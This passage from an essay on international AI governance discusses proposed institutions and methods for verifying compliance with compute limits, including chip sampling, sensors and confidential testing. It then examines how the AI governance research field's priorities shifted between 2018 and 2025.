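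The history of arms control suggests that trust is the least necessary of the six. The United States and the Soviet Union hardly trusted each other in 1987, when they signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that new ways of verifying missiles helped make that treaty possible. States accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention only after spending decades working out how to verify it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. A government that expects a rival's AI to overpower it will want much better evidence of compliance than the Biological Weapons Convention provides.

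Harack and colleagues also give a more pessimistic reading of this history, in which no agreement has ever significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute, and advanced AI may have none. The great powers gave up biological weapons, for example, while they still had nuclear weapons, which they considered more useful. But Harack and colleagues also note that new technologies have sometimes led governments to consider institutions they would have dismissed in calmer times.

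### Institutions from 2018 and 2023

The 2018 agenda describes four kinds of international body, in order of increasing power:

- A *standards agency* would set and administer safety standards, so that everyone knew what counted as compliance.
- A *compliance body*, like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would also check whether states kept the rules and authorise sanctions against those that did not.
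- An *enforcement body* would be strong enough to make states comply.
- A *development authority* would control the dangerous technology itself and hold a monopoly on it, largely outside the control of the great powers.

Dafoe thought a standards agency was almost certainly feasible and worth pursuing. A development authority has a precedent in the Atomic Development Authority, which American officials proposed after the Second World War. That plan failed, and Dafoe asks, without answering, what could persuade a great power to give up so much control today.

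Five years later he helped write a more detailed set of proposals, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). It lists the tasks that might need an international body, then groups them into four institutions. (Lewis Ho, the lead author, is not the Ho who measured algorithmic progress.) In the same year, *International governance of civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues), which Reuel and colleagues cite, proposed a body that would certify whole countries.

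| Body | What it would do | Who would take part | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on about risks and benefits | Scientists from many countries | The UN's climate science panel |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | Above all, states with leading developers | The IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) |
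| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and share access to it | Governments and companies | Gavi, the vaccine alliance |
| AI Safety Project | Give safety researchers computing power and access to models | Leading researchers and engineers | CERN, the particle physics laboratory |
| Trager and colleagues' certification body | Certify that a state supervises civilian AI properly | States that want to trade in AI products and chips | ICAO |

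None of these bodies could enforce its own rules, and none would have a monopoly on the technology. The Collaborative comes closest to Dafoe's development authority, but it would work alongside private companies. Ho and colleagues also say more than the 2018 agenda about why a state would join. The Collaborative could offer its AI only to countries that accepted the Governance Organization's rules, and governments could set the same condition for access to computing power.

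Each proposed institution would face a difficulty. A Commission on Frontier AI would have little research to summarise, whereas the climate panel's recent assessment drew on 14,000 papers. International standards take a long time to agree, and within a year a frontier model may be outdated and widely available. The Safety Project might draw researchers away from the companies whose models they need to study. The Collaborative would have to spread powerful systems without spreading dangerous ones. Some of the paper's authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and such companies could sell the Collaborative access to their systems.

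Certification relies on a trade incentive. Countries can refuse flights from places that lack ICAO certification, and Trager and colleagues propose that they similarly refuse products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. Certified countries could also withhold inputs such as specialised chips from uncertified ones. If proper supervision cost a country one billion dollars a year and exclusion cost it three billion, it would have good reason to join. The incentive is weakest for the United States and China, which have large markets of their own and the most advanced developers. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so it would not resolve a military race.

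Certifiers would mostly check that a state has suitable laws and that its regulator applies them. This is much less intrusive than inspecting companies, and it works well if the regulator wants to catch offenders. When states are rivals, inspectors have to consider that a government may be helping its own companies cheat. The verification proposals address this harder case.

### How inspectors would check a declaration

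In MIRI's summary of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, other countries need to know where a state's AI chips are, what it uses them for, and what the resulting systems can do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task down further. They consider only *large-scale* computing, by which they mean thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Their scheme works roughly as follows:

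1. *The state declares its chips and their use.* Owners report their data centres and large stocks of chips. Users report what they run on them, including models, data and code, through technology that keeps the details confidential.
2. *Inspectors confirm the stock.* They choose chips at random and check that each is where the state says it is. They also trace a sample from the factory to eventual destruction.
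3. *Inspectors check the use.* A state could describe a forbidden training run as weather simulation. Inspectors rerun random pieces of the declared work to see whether they get about the same result.
4. *Inspectors test the declared models, data and code.* A declaration can be honest and still reveal a violation, such as training on prohibited biological data, that the state hopes nobody will notice.
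5. *Inspectors look for anything the state left out.* They search for hidden data centres, and for unreported work in the ones they know about.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model, had already proposed a way to check training runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory, which an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough records to prove which training run had produced those weights. Governments would also monitor the chip supply so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

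Random sampling makes such inspections practical. Suppose a state declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run. Inspectors who examined 500 randomly chosen chips would have a better than 99 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 10,000. They would still have to recognise what that chip's snapshot showed, and the state must not have tampered with it.

Sampling cannot find chips that the state never declared. Harack and colleagues explain that a state can easily show that a data centre exists, but not that it has no others. Because the supply of chips is limited, each chip that inspectors account for leaves fewer that could be in a secret site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* separates methods that need the suspected state's permission, such as inspections, from *national technical means*, such as satellites, which need little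 or none. Satellites might miss a data centre under the sea, but few companies know how to build one, and someone at such a company might reveal it.

Baker and colleagues judge a verification plan by its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false reports about chip use but only 20 per cent of secret sites, the state would build a secret site and face only a 20 per cent chance of being caught.

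### What an undeclared share is worth

Suppose that an agreement forbids training runs of 10²⁷ operations or more, the highest of the limits in the proposals described earlier. A state has a million chips, each about as fast as Nvidia's H100, and declares only some of them. At full speed each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice it might reach 40 per cent of that. With *N* undeclared chips, the forbidden run takes

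*days = 10²⁷ ÷ (N × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400)*

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The last column shows the time once better algorithms have cut the compute needed for the same capability to a tenth.

| Undeclared share | Undeclared chips | Time for 10²⁷ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 7.9 years | 9.5 months |
| 5% | 50,000 | 19 months | 8 weeks |
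| 10% | 100,000 | 9.5 months | 4 weeks |
| 20% | 200,000 | 4.8 months | 2 weeks |

If the state hides 5 per cent of its chips, inspectors who search every six months get three chances to find the site before the run ends. If each search has an even chance of succeeding, they have about an 88 per cent chance of finding it in time. After the tenfold improvement in algorithms, a state that started the run just after one search would finish well before the next. At the rates of progress discussed earlier, that improvement could take about two years, or only one.

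Instead of hiding chips, the state could misreport 5 per cent of the machine time in its declared data centres. This would give it as much computing power as 50,000 secret chips, although spreading the work around might slow it down. It could also combine a few secret chips with a little misreported time, so that each violation was small enough to escape notice. The agreement would therefore need measurements accurate to within a few per cent, and more accurate each year.

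The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak here because the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls several-fold a year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely, but they think it could cover the newest systems long enough for people to understand them and prepare defences. Governments could extend this period by limiting chip manufacturing and perhaps expensive experiments with algorithms, at considerable economic cost.

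### Six layers

Baker and colleagues do not expect any one verification method to be reliable enough, so they propose six "layers", each of which could in principle cover the whole task if fully developed.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the models, data and code they run | Limited versions exist, probably open to hacking | States might have to replace millions of chips |
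| Network taps | Separate devices record samples of the data that chips exchange | Needs design and testing | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, heat or other signals | Needs design and testing | Imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially to inspectors | Nearly ready | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
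| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Nearly ready | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Features built into chips give the clearest view of what a chip does, because the chip records it, but they are also the hardest to trust. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100 chips would cost 120 billion dollars, so a fault discovered after an agreement began could be extremely expensive to fix.

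Sensors avoid this problem because engineers can attach them to existing chips. A power meter can show that a data centre uses more electricity than its declared work needs, but not which model a chip is training. Precise results might require a sensor for each chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor for each rack of servers would be much cheaper but less accurate. In the worked example, an error of 5 per cent could hide the equivalent of 50,000 chips.

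Verification can rely on people because large AI projects have many staff, which makes secrets harder to keep. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. However, a government could give the forbidden work to a small, carefully vetted team, and automation may also reduce the number of people who need to know about it. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

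The six layers probably give less protection than they would if they were independent. Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each have a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation. Their combined chance is 78 per cent if they are independent, but it stays at 40 per cent if one loyal and closely watched team can defeat all three. The technical layers are less vulnerable to this problem because cheating on them tends to involve other people, such as engineers who know how to alter a chip.

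Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every way of cheating they had identified, but most of these answers have not been put into practice. Their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed, although they interviewed 18 experts to look for mistakes.

### Inspections and secrets

Better inspections can make the inspected state less safe, because an inspector who visits a military base to count missiles may also learn how to attack it. Harack and colleagues take this problem from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who used it to help explain why arms control is rare. Saddam Hussein, for example, obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers could use what inspectors learned about his security forces to overthrow him. A state may therefore refuse inspections even if it has nothing forbidden to hide.

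In its explainer on verification, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that a scheme that would be reasonable for traffic statistics might be unacceptable for the Coca-Cola formula. AI data centres contain secrets like the formula, including model weights, unpublished algorithms and users' data. Some may also serve armies and intelligence agencies, which would not want an enemy to know where their chips are.

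How serious the problem is depends on how much an inspection reveals beyond the question of compliance. Harack and colleagues therefore want computers to do most of the checking, in a neutral data centre that the states build and guard together:

1. When the state's chips run a piece of work, they produce a *cryptographic commitment*. This is a short string of characters that depends on the exact data, model and code but does not reveal them.
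2. The state sends the string to the neutral data centre straight away, and can no longer change its account of the work.
3. Later it sends the real data, model and code to the neutral centre in encrypted form. A computer there calculates the string again. A match shows that the material is genuine.
4. The other state supplies its tests, also in secret. The computer runs them and releases only the result.

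If a check's only result is "pass" or "fail", a spy can learn very little from it. A model with one terabyte of weights contains eight trillion bits. A million pass-or-fail results would reveal at most a million bits, or about one eight-millionth of the model.

The state's own chips could produce the commitments using confidential computing, which some leading chips already support, or new devices in the network could produce them from the data that passes between chips. If both methods were used, a hidden fault in one would not necessarily defeat the other. Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have tested a small part of this by running confidential safety evaluations on existing hardware. All three wanted that trial to succeed, whereas the real system would have to work when one side was trying to break it.

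Harack and colleagues suggest putting military data centres in movable containers. Inspectors would check and seal the equipment, and the army could then move it to a secret place while monitoring continued.

These methods answer the objection about stolen models better than the objection about intelligence. A rival that sees a "fail" on a test for cyberattack skills learns that the state has a powerful cyber weapon, even if the rival never sees the model. The side that writes the tests also wants to keep them secret, as an auditor would, while the side that takes them wants to be sure they are not a disguised way to steal information. Baker and colleagues would let the state being tested examine the program that runs the tests and limit what that program may do or release. In April 2026, *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) still described the new tools as ones that "could" make AI governance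 credible without exposing secrets.

### How long it would take

Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 which agreements states could verify immediately, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
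| Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The estimate suggests that limits on AI training could be verified, but that promises about military AI would be hard to verify. An army that let inspectors examine the software in its drones would give an enemy a chance to find their faults.

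The time needed to prepare verification depends mostly on the hardware. Harack and colleagues think that engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. New features inside chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to make the new chips and enough of them would have to come into use. Baker and colleagues give no dates, but they say that methods based on staff need relatively little preparation, and that a determined state could probably get round the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress.

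The estimate of several months looks optimistic for a complete system. It fits a simple device whose design both sides have accepted, but Baker and colleagues point to unsolved problems in interpreting the measurements, and Harack and colleagues concede that nobody knows how difficult or expensive the network devices would be at scale. Miles Brundage helped write both reports, so they are not fully independent. However, Harack and colleagues assumed that developers could train models across many small sites and that algorithms would improve quickly. If either assumption is wrong, their scheme should be easier to build than they expect.

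The five years of serious effort had hardly begun by then. Baker and colleagues wrote that most of the technical problems they listed were receiving little or no work. They mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices, enough to buy about 137 H100 chips at the price they use. They expected a further $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for a broader range of hardware. According to Harack and colleagues, a government that wanted to verify a data-centre agreement by a certain date would have to start at least a year earlier, and perhaps several years earlier.

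### What field trials would show

Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects first, then attacks by the best available specialists, and mass production last. Companies could volunteer for the pilots or run them with a public institute.

The most useful trial would include deliberate cheating. A company could lend a working cluster to two teams. One would secretly use 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the machine time to train a forbidden model, and the other would try to detect it from sensor readings and declarations. After enough attempts, the organisers would know the smallest violation the method can detect, which determines how long a cheat would need in the worked example. They could also measure how much the checks slow down ordinary work.

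The same trial should count false alarms. If inspectors check 1,000 data centres every month and wrongly suspect 1 per cent of them, they will raise 120 false alarms a year, some by one nuclear power against another. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and only later demand that a data centre stop work. These steps take time, so a method with many false alarms would give a real cheat longer to finish.

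Other trials could test whether inspections leak secrets and whether inspectors can detect hidden chips. Specialists could try to steal a model through the inspection equipment, with a large reward for success. A friendly government could hide several thousand chips, and inspectors could try to detect that they were missing using sales records, electricity use and interviews. This would be harder in a country that controlled the records and the staff, so inspectors would learn more from a failure than from a success.

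No company can reproduce a government's control over chip factories, cloud providers and the police. The nearest substitute would be a small shared cluster that American and Chinese engineers inspected together, with each side free to take the other's devices apart. This would show whether the two sides could agree on a design they both trusted, which Harack and colleagues' plan requires first, but not what either government would do if the devices later detected a violation. The IAEA has long had inspectors and cameras, but it reports apparent violations to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto.

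## How large the change in priorities was and what caused it

In 2018 Dafoe asked how states could avoid a race, and in 2024 Reuel and colleagues asked how to check where an exported chip is. This contrast appears to support the common account that researchers began with long-run strategy and then moved on to practical tools, but the different purposes of the two documents could also explain it.

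### What the contents pages show

The table divides three documents into their main parts, leaving out introductions, conclusions and appendices. The 2024 catalogue is a collection of separate problem areas, so the table gives the number of areas instead of pages.

| Document | Main part | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 agenda | Technical landscape | 19 pages | 51% |
| | AI politics | 14 pages | 38% |
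| | AI ideal governance | 4 pages | 11% |
| 2024 catalogue | Assessment | 9 areas | 24% |
| | Access | 5 areas | 13% |
| | Verification | 8 areas | 21% |
| | Security | 10 areas | 26% |
| | Operationalization | 2 areas | 5% |
| | Ecosystem monitoring | 4 areas | 11% |
| 2025 agenda | Off switch and halt | 16 pages | 35% |
| | US national project | 15 pages | 33% |
| | Light-touch regulation | 7 pages | 15% |
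| | Threat of sabotage | 5 pages | 11% |
| | Understanding the world | 3 pages | 7% |

Page counts measure how much attention a subject received, not how highly the author ranked it. Dafoe warned in his preface that he might cover subjects outside his expertise in less detail than their importance deserved. The number of problem areas is an even rougher measure, because Reuel and colleagues could have split one area into two without adding any text.

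Even so, the table weakens the common account. Just over half of the 2018 text, 19 pages, was already technical. Nine of those pages were about AI safety, six mapped what AI might become able to do, and four were about measuring and forecasting progress. Hardly any of this was about building tools for a regulator. The clearest change is therefore within technical work, from predicting AI to checking it. Verification shared two pages of the 2018 agenda with standards, enforcement and control, but it has eight of the catalogue's 38 areas. Compute had no heading of its own in 2018, but it has eight areas in the catalogue and about four pages in the 2025 agenda.

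The 2024 catalogue is also not evidence that the field dropped politics, because Reuel and colleagues left politics out on purpose. In the journal version, they describe technical AI governance as one part of a wider field that includes political science, economics and philosophy.

The 2025 agenda then returns to strategy. Barnett and Scher spend 43 of its 46 pages on four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, including four pages on how to secure and measure an American lead. Dafoe had spent five pages on race dynamics and how to avoid or end a race, so the amount of attention was similar even though the questions had changed.

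Some subjects did disappear from the headings. The 2018 agenda has about two pages on inequality, job losses and redistribution, and four on ideal governance, while the 2025 agenda has no heading for either. But research on a subject can still grow elsewhere after the general agendas drop it. GovAI hired its first staff researcher on the automation of work in 2023, and by 2025 the economics of AI was one of its main research areas.

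The broad agendas from 2018 and 2025 differ less than the common account suggests. The addition of specialised documents, such as the 2024 catalogue, was a larger change.

### How the definition changed

| Date | Author | What "AI governance" means | Which AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Dafoe | The study of how humanity can best manage the transition to advanced AI | Systems well beyond those of 2018 |
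| 2019 | Dafoe | The processes by which people make and implement decisions | AI in general |
| 2023 | Maas, in *Advanced AI Governance* | The study and shaping of norms, laws and institutions, to help the world choose a role for advanced AI | Existing and future systems |
| 2024 | Reuel and colleagues | The processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions | AI in general |

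The 2018 definition includes the goal of managing the transition well, while the 2024 definition has no goal and so covers bad governance as well as good. The 2024 definition also applies equally to a hospital's scheduling software and a future superhuman system. Taken alone, these two definitions suggest that the field became broader and more neutral.

The other two definitions complicate this. Dafoe was already using nearly the 2024 wording in his 2019 slides, more than three years before ChatGPT. He stated the goal separately, describing good governance as effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. In 2023, Maas put a goal back into the definition. The only clear addition in the 2024 definition is enforcement, which fits a paper that catalogues tools for making rules work.

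Some of the apparent move from long-run to present concerns happened because AI advanced, and this matters more than any of these changes in wording. In a footnote to the 2018 agenda, Dafoe explains that "advanced AI" means systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those that existed in 2018. Companies now sell systems far more capable than anything available then, so a researcher who studied advanced AI throughout could have gone from forecasting it to testing it without changing subject.

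### Five possible causes

At least five causes could explain the growth of practical work, and each leads to a different prediction:

- *Demand from policymakers.* Officials wanted usable proposals after 2022. If this was the main cause, practical work should have increased sharply after that year and followed the subjects of pending laws.
- *More capable models.* Researchers could study real systems instead of imagined ones. Their topics should then follow what models can do, including topics no official has asked about.
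- *Funding.* Donors began to pay for different work. Research should then have changed soon after their preferences did.
- *Technical researchers.* Engineers and computer scientists joined the field. Most work on tools should then come from newcomers, while earlier members carry on much as before.
- *A maturing field.* Broad questions led to narrower ones, and people specialised. Practical work should then have begun before 2022 and grown alongside political work.

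These causes can reinforce one another. Better models alarm officials, the officials' questions attract donors, and the donors pay for new researchers. The evidence can at best show which cause came first and which causes could not have produced the change alone.

### What GovAI's annual reports show

GovAI's reports give a nearly continuous record of one influential group. In its report for 2018, GovAI described the field as "in its infancy". Its main publications for 2019 included a large survey of American public opinion on AI. For 2020, it listed *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which Dafoe wrote with researchers from DeepMind and elsewhere. Dafoe, the political agenda's leading author, was thus helping computer scientists list technical problems two years before ChatGPT, which supports the idea that the field was maturing.

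Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018) traces GovAI to a research centre founded in 2015 to work on unsolved problems in AI policy and development. The centre was interested in policy from the start, although it was mainly concerned with the long term.

The best evidence for demand comes from the report on 2023 and early 2024, in which GovAI (2024) wrote that policymakers had "quite abruptly" woken up to the possibility that AI could transform the world. Governments and companies felt pressure to act but did not know what to do, and there were few concrete proposals. GovAI wrote memos for the British government, lent it staff and commented on American export controls. It hired the researcher on automation partly to stay ahead of shifting policy priorities, so at least one new line of work came from a guess about what officials would want to know next.

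GovAI has a reason to emphasise this demand because donors read its reports. Dafoe wrote in August 2018 that leaders of governments and firms were already asking for policy guidance. After 2022, it's likely that more of them were asking and that they needed answers sooner.

The same report suggests that demand helped bring technical researchers to GovAI, so their recruitment there looks more like a response to demand than a separate cause. For 2024, GovAI planned to take on visiting scholars with a wider range of skills and to put more emphasis on technical expertise. A year later, GovAI (2025) listed the International Conference on Machine Learning among the places where its work had appeared.

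GovAI's report on 2025 (GovAI, 2026) provides the best evidence that better models changed the questions researchers asked. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, recalled that the most impressive AI systems when it was founded were "more or less toys". By 2025 its researchers were running experiments that nobody could have run on those systems. In one randomised trial, AI tools raised productivity by 34 to 140 per cent on most of the legal tasks tested.

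Another project, by Luca Righetti, estimated what test results imply about the risk of terrorism. He assumed that AI raised the share of science graduates able to produce a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. On his model, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent. Righetti acknowledged that the estimate is very uncertain, but companies that test their models for biological skills can use it to relate their results to a level of risk. Such an estimate had little practical use before those tests existed.

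Other GovAI projects from 2025 responded to current government policy. Researchers studied how the US Department of Labor could carry out its task of measuring AI's effects on jobs, and whether a labelling rule in the EU's AI Act covers the activity of AI agents. Demand from policymakers and better models therefore both shaped GovAI's work that year.

GovAI also reported that its research covered a wider range of subjects in 2025 than before. Its research staff grew from 11 to 17, and it set up separate teams for risk management and for threat modelling, the study of how AI could cause particular harms. The wider range suggests that GovAI did more than replace research on strategy with work on tools.

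### What the funding shows

Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, supported GovAI throughout this period. In its report for 2018, GovAI thanked Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute. By early 2024, Open Philanthropy had given GovAI more money than any other funder.

The funder was also close to the original agenda, in which Dafoe thanks two of its staff, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, and quotes an essay by Karnofsky to explain how large a transition AI might bring. It thus supported both the early strategic work and the later practical work, so its presence alone cannot explain the change in priorities, although a change in its preferences could.

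The funder's preferences do seem to have changed. Muehlhauser, who led its grants on AI governance, wrote in about 2021 that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly improve the outcome. In April 2023, he wrote in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) that "much has changed since then" and proposed a dozen goals. By then ChatGPT was almost five months old and the United States had restricted chip exports to China. Better models and official interest may therefore have started the change, with funding passing on their effects.

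A grant's effect on research priorities also depends on its form. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* (2023) records a $3 million grant to GovAI in May 2023 for general support, which let GovAI do more work without requiring it to study any particular subject. GovAI might still have chosen topics it expected the funder to like, because it depended on a few large donors. Its managers saw this dependence as a weakness and planned to look for more donors.

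A call for proposals is better evidence of a funder's influence than a general grant, because it lists the subjects the funder will pay for. If Open Philanthropy asked for work on secure chips and most papers on the subject appeared a year or two later, the call may have caused them. If most of the papers came first, the funder was probably following the field.

### What the surveys show

The most usefully timed survey is Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned. In October and November 2022, the organisation invited 229 people with knowledge of longtermist AI governance, and 107 (47 per cent) replied. Rethink Priorities asked them for their overall plan for managing transformative AI, how they would feel about money going to each of 53 *intermediate goals*, how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was, and when they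 expected transformative AI.

An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce the risk of AI accidents" but less specific than a single project. Rethink Priorities gives "develop better/cheaper malaria vaccines" as an example from global health. It ran the survey because it thought a lack of strategic clarity was holding the field back.

Rethink Priorities collected the answers before most people had heard of ChatGPT and many months before the first AI Safety Summit, so people in the field wanted to turn strategy into practical goals before official interest surged. This supports the explanation that the field was maturing, and the source of the survey's commission suggests that funding also played a role. Policy may still have had some influence, since the United States issued its chip controls in the same October.

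Half a year later GovAI published *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a survey on laboratory practices that 51 of the 92 invited experts answered. Its questions were about practices a company could adopt the following month, and so were more specific than the earlier survey's questions about goals worth funding. But the two surveys had different organisers and respondents, so comparing them cannot show that anyone's priorities changed.

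Repeating the 2022 survey with the same 53 goals would help separate the explanations. Suppose support for funding technical tools rose from 40 per cent in the original survey to 60 per cent in the new one. If support was still 40 per cent among the original respondents but 80 per cent among newcomers, who made up half the new sample, the rise would point to an influx of new people, with hardly anyone having changed their mind. If support among the original respondents had also risen to 60 per cent, events or arguments must have persuaded some of them.

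### Old members and newcomers

The names in the documents give some idea of how much of the field is new. Some early members stayed, including Garfinkel, whose interests show how political questions can lead to technical ones. Dafoe's 2019 slides list Garfinkel's project on the "political implications of crypto", and Garfinkel later helped write the 2024 catalogue, which has many problems for cryptographers.

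But only two of the catalogue's 33 authors, Garfinkel and Robert Trager, are among the 39 people thanked on the opening page of the 2018 agenda. Many of the other 31 work in computer science departments or at AI companies. This supports the idea that the influx of technical researchers partly explains the change in priorities, at least in the catalogue.

The overlap makes the field look newer than it is. Markus Anderljung is not among the 39, yet GovAI's report for 2019 already lists him as the contact for people who wanted to work there. Technical AI safety researchers also took part from the beginning, and Dafoe thanks four of them, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike. Some newcomers learned the subject inside the field. According to GovAI, Lennart Heim arrived on a fellowship with limited experience and became a leading figure within two years.

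This evidence suggests that the field was already moving towards practical questions before 2022, and that demand from policymakers then greatly sped up the change. Better models probably caused much of that demand. Funding and technical recruits were necessary for the work to grow, but both seem to have responded to the change at least as much as they caused it.

### What counting publications could add

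A *bibliometric* study, which counts publications by subject and year, would measure the change more directly than a comparison of agendas. It would have to report both the number of publications on each subject and their share of the total, because in a field growing this fast a subject's share could fall even as work on it increased. GovAI, for example, had 12 fellows in 2022, 24 in 2023, 37 in 2024 and 74 in 2025. If all 12 had studied politics in 2022 and only a quarter of the 74 did in 2025, the share would have fallen from 100 to 25 per cent while the number rose from 12 to about 18.

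Anyone counting would also need a rule for work that fits more than one category. A report on how inspectors could verify a treaty on AI chips belongs to both politics and engineering, and putting all such reports in one group could create or hide a trend. Publication dates are a smaller problem. The journal version of the catalogue came out nine months after the first version, so a count based only on journals would place the same work in a different year. It would also miss the many reports, blog posts and private memos the field relies on.

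### Whether agendas steer research or record it

A new agenda can help cause a change in priorities if researchers choose questions because it lists them, but it is only evidence of a change if it mostly describes what people are already doing. Dafoe planned to revise his agenda to "reflect the changing research landscape", while Reuel and colleagues hoped to "catalyse" new work.

Some of the work that Dafoe presented under the 2018 agenda's headings predates the agenda. His 2019 slides include the survey of AI researchers that he and four colleagues released in May 2017, two months before he finished the agenda's first draft. The survey of American public opinion came out after the agenda and fits its section on that subject. But Dafoe helped write both the survey and the agenda, so the match shows only that he followed his own plan.

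Barnett and Scher's agenda shows the same pattern. It asks about trends in the compute that frontier AI systems require, and later in 2025 MIRI published an estimate of how fast the compute needed for a given ability was falling. The agenda may have led MIRI to study this, or MIRI may have listed a question it already planned to answer.

It is better evidence of an agenda's influence when people outside the group that wrote it use it. Reuel and colleagues cite Dafoe on AI races to justify work on security, which links a political question to technical work. But the link is weak, because they might well have included the same security problems without the 2018 agenda.

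Researchers could test the influence of the 2024 catalogue by pairing each of its problems with a similar one that it left out, and counting the papers on both before and after July 2024. If papers on both groups of problems doubled, the whole field was growing and the catalogue made little difference. If papers on the listed problems doubled but papers on the others rose by only a fifth, the catalogue may have influenced what people worked on, or its authors may have been good at spotting problems that were about to become popular. Researchers could help decide between these explanations by interviewing authors who had no part in the catalogue about when they chose their question and where they first saw it.
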